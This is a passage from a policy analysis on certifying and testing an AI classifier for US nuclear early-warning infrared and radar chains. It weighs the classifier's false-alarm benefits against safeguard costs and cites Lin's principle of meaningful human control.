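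The authority would have to certify the infrared and radar chains together and repeat the joint test after an update to either one. An update to the infrared classifier changes which events it abstains on, and so changes the radar's error rate given abstention, even if the radar itself has not changed.

Stored data would speed up testing, because testers could replay old events through the new version instead of waiting seven months for 300 new abstentions. They would have to keep some events hidden from the developers, who might otherwise tune the new version until it passed.

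### Whether the classifier is worth the cost

All of this costs money, and the United States might not need the classifier at all. If rules and analysts can handle the hardest 5 percent of events, they could presumably handle the rest.

The best argument for using the classifier is its accuracy on ordinary events. Suppose it answers 10,500 harmless events a year and wrongly reports a launch on 1 percent of them, while the second reader would do so on 3 percent. With the classifier, the infrared chain would produce about 105 false launch reports a year instead of 315. Hays adds that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give officials more time to confer. These benefits would have to justify the extra readers, separate suppliers, direct lines and repeated tests. Omitting those safeguards could save money but would leave the fallback unproven.

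Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, similarly expects AI to make nuclear forces more efficient, for example in predicting maintenance needs and planning operations, but warns that some of its risks are inherent in machine learning. The first of his five principles is to keep meaningful human control over nuclear decisions. By that standard, a classifier that predicts when a radar needs a new part is easier to justify than one that decides what the radar has detected. A wrong prediction about a part may waste money or put one radar out of service for a while, but operators don't have to catch the mistake within half an hour.
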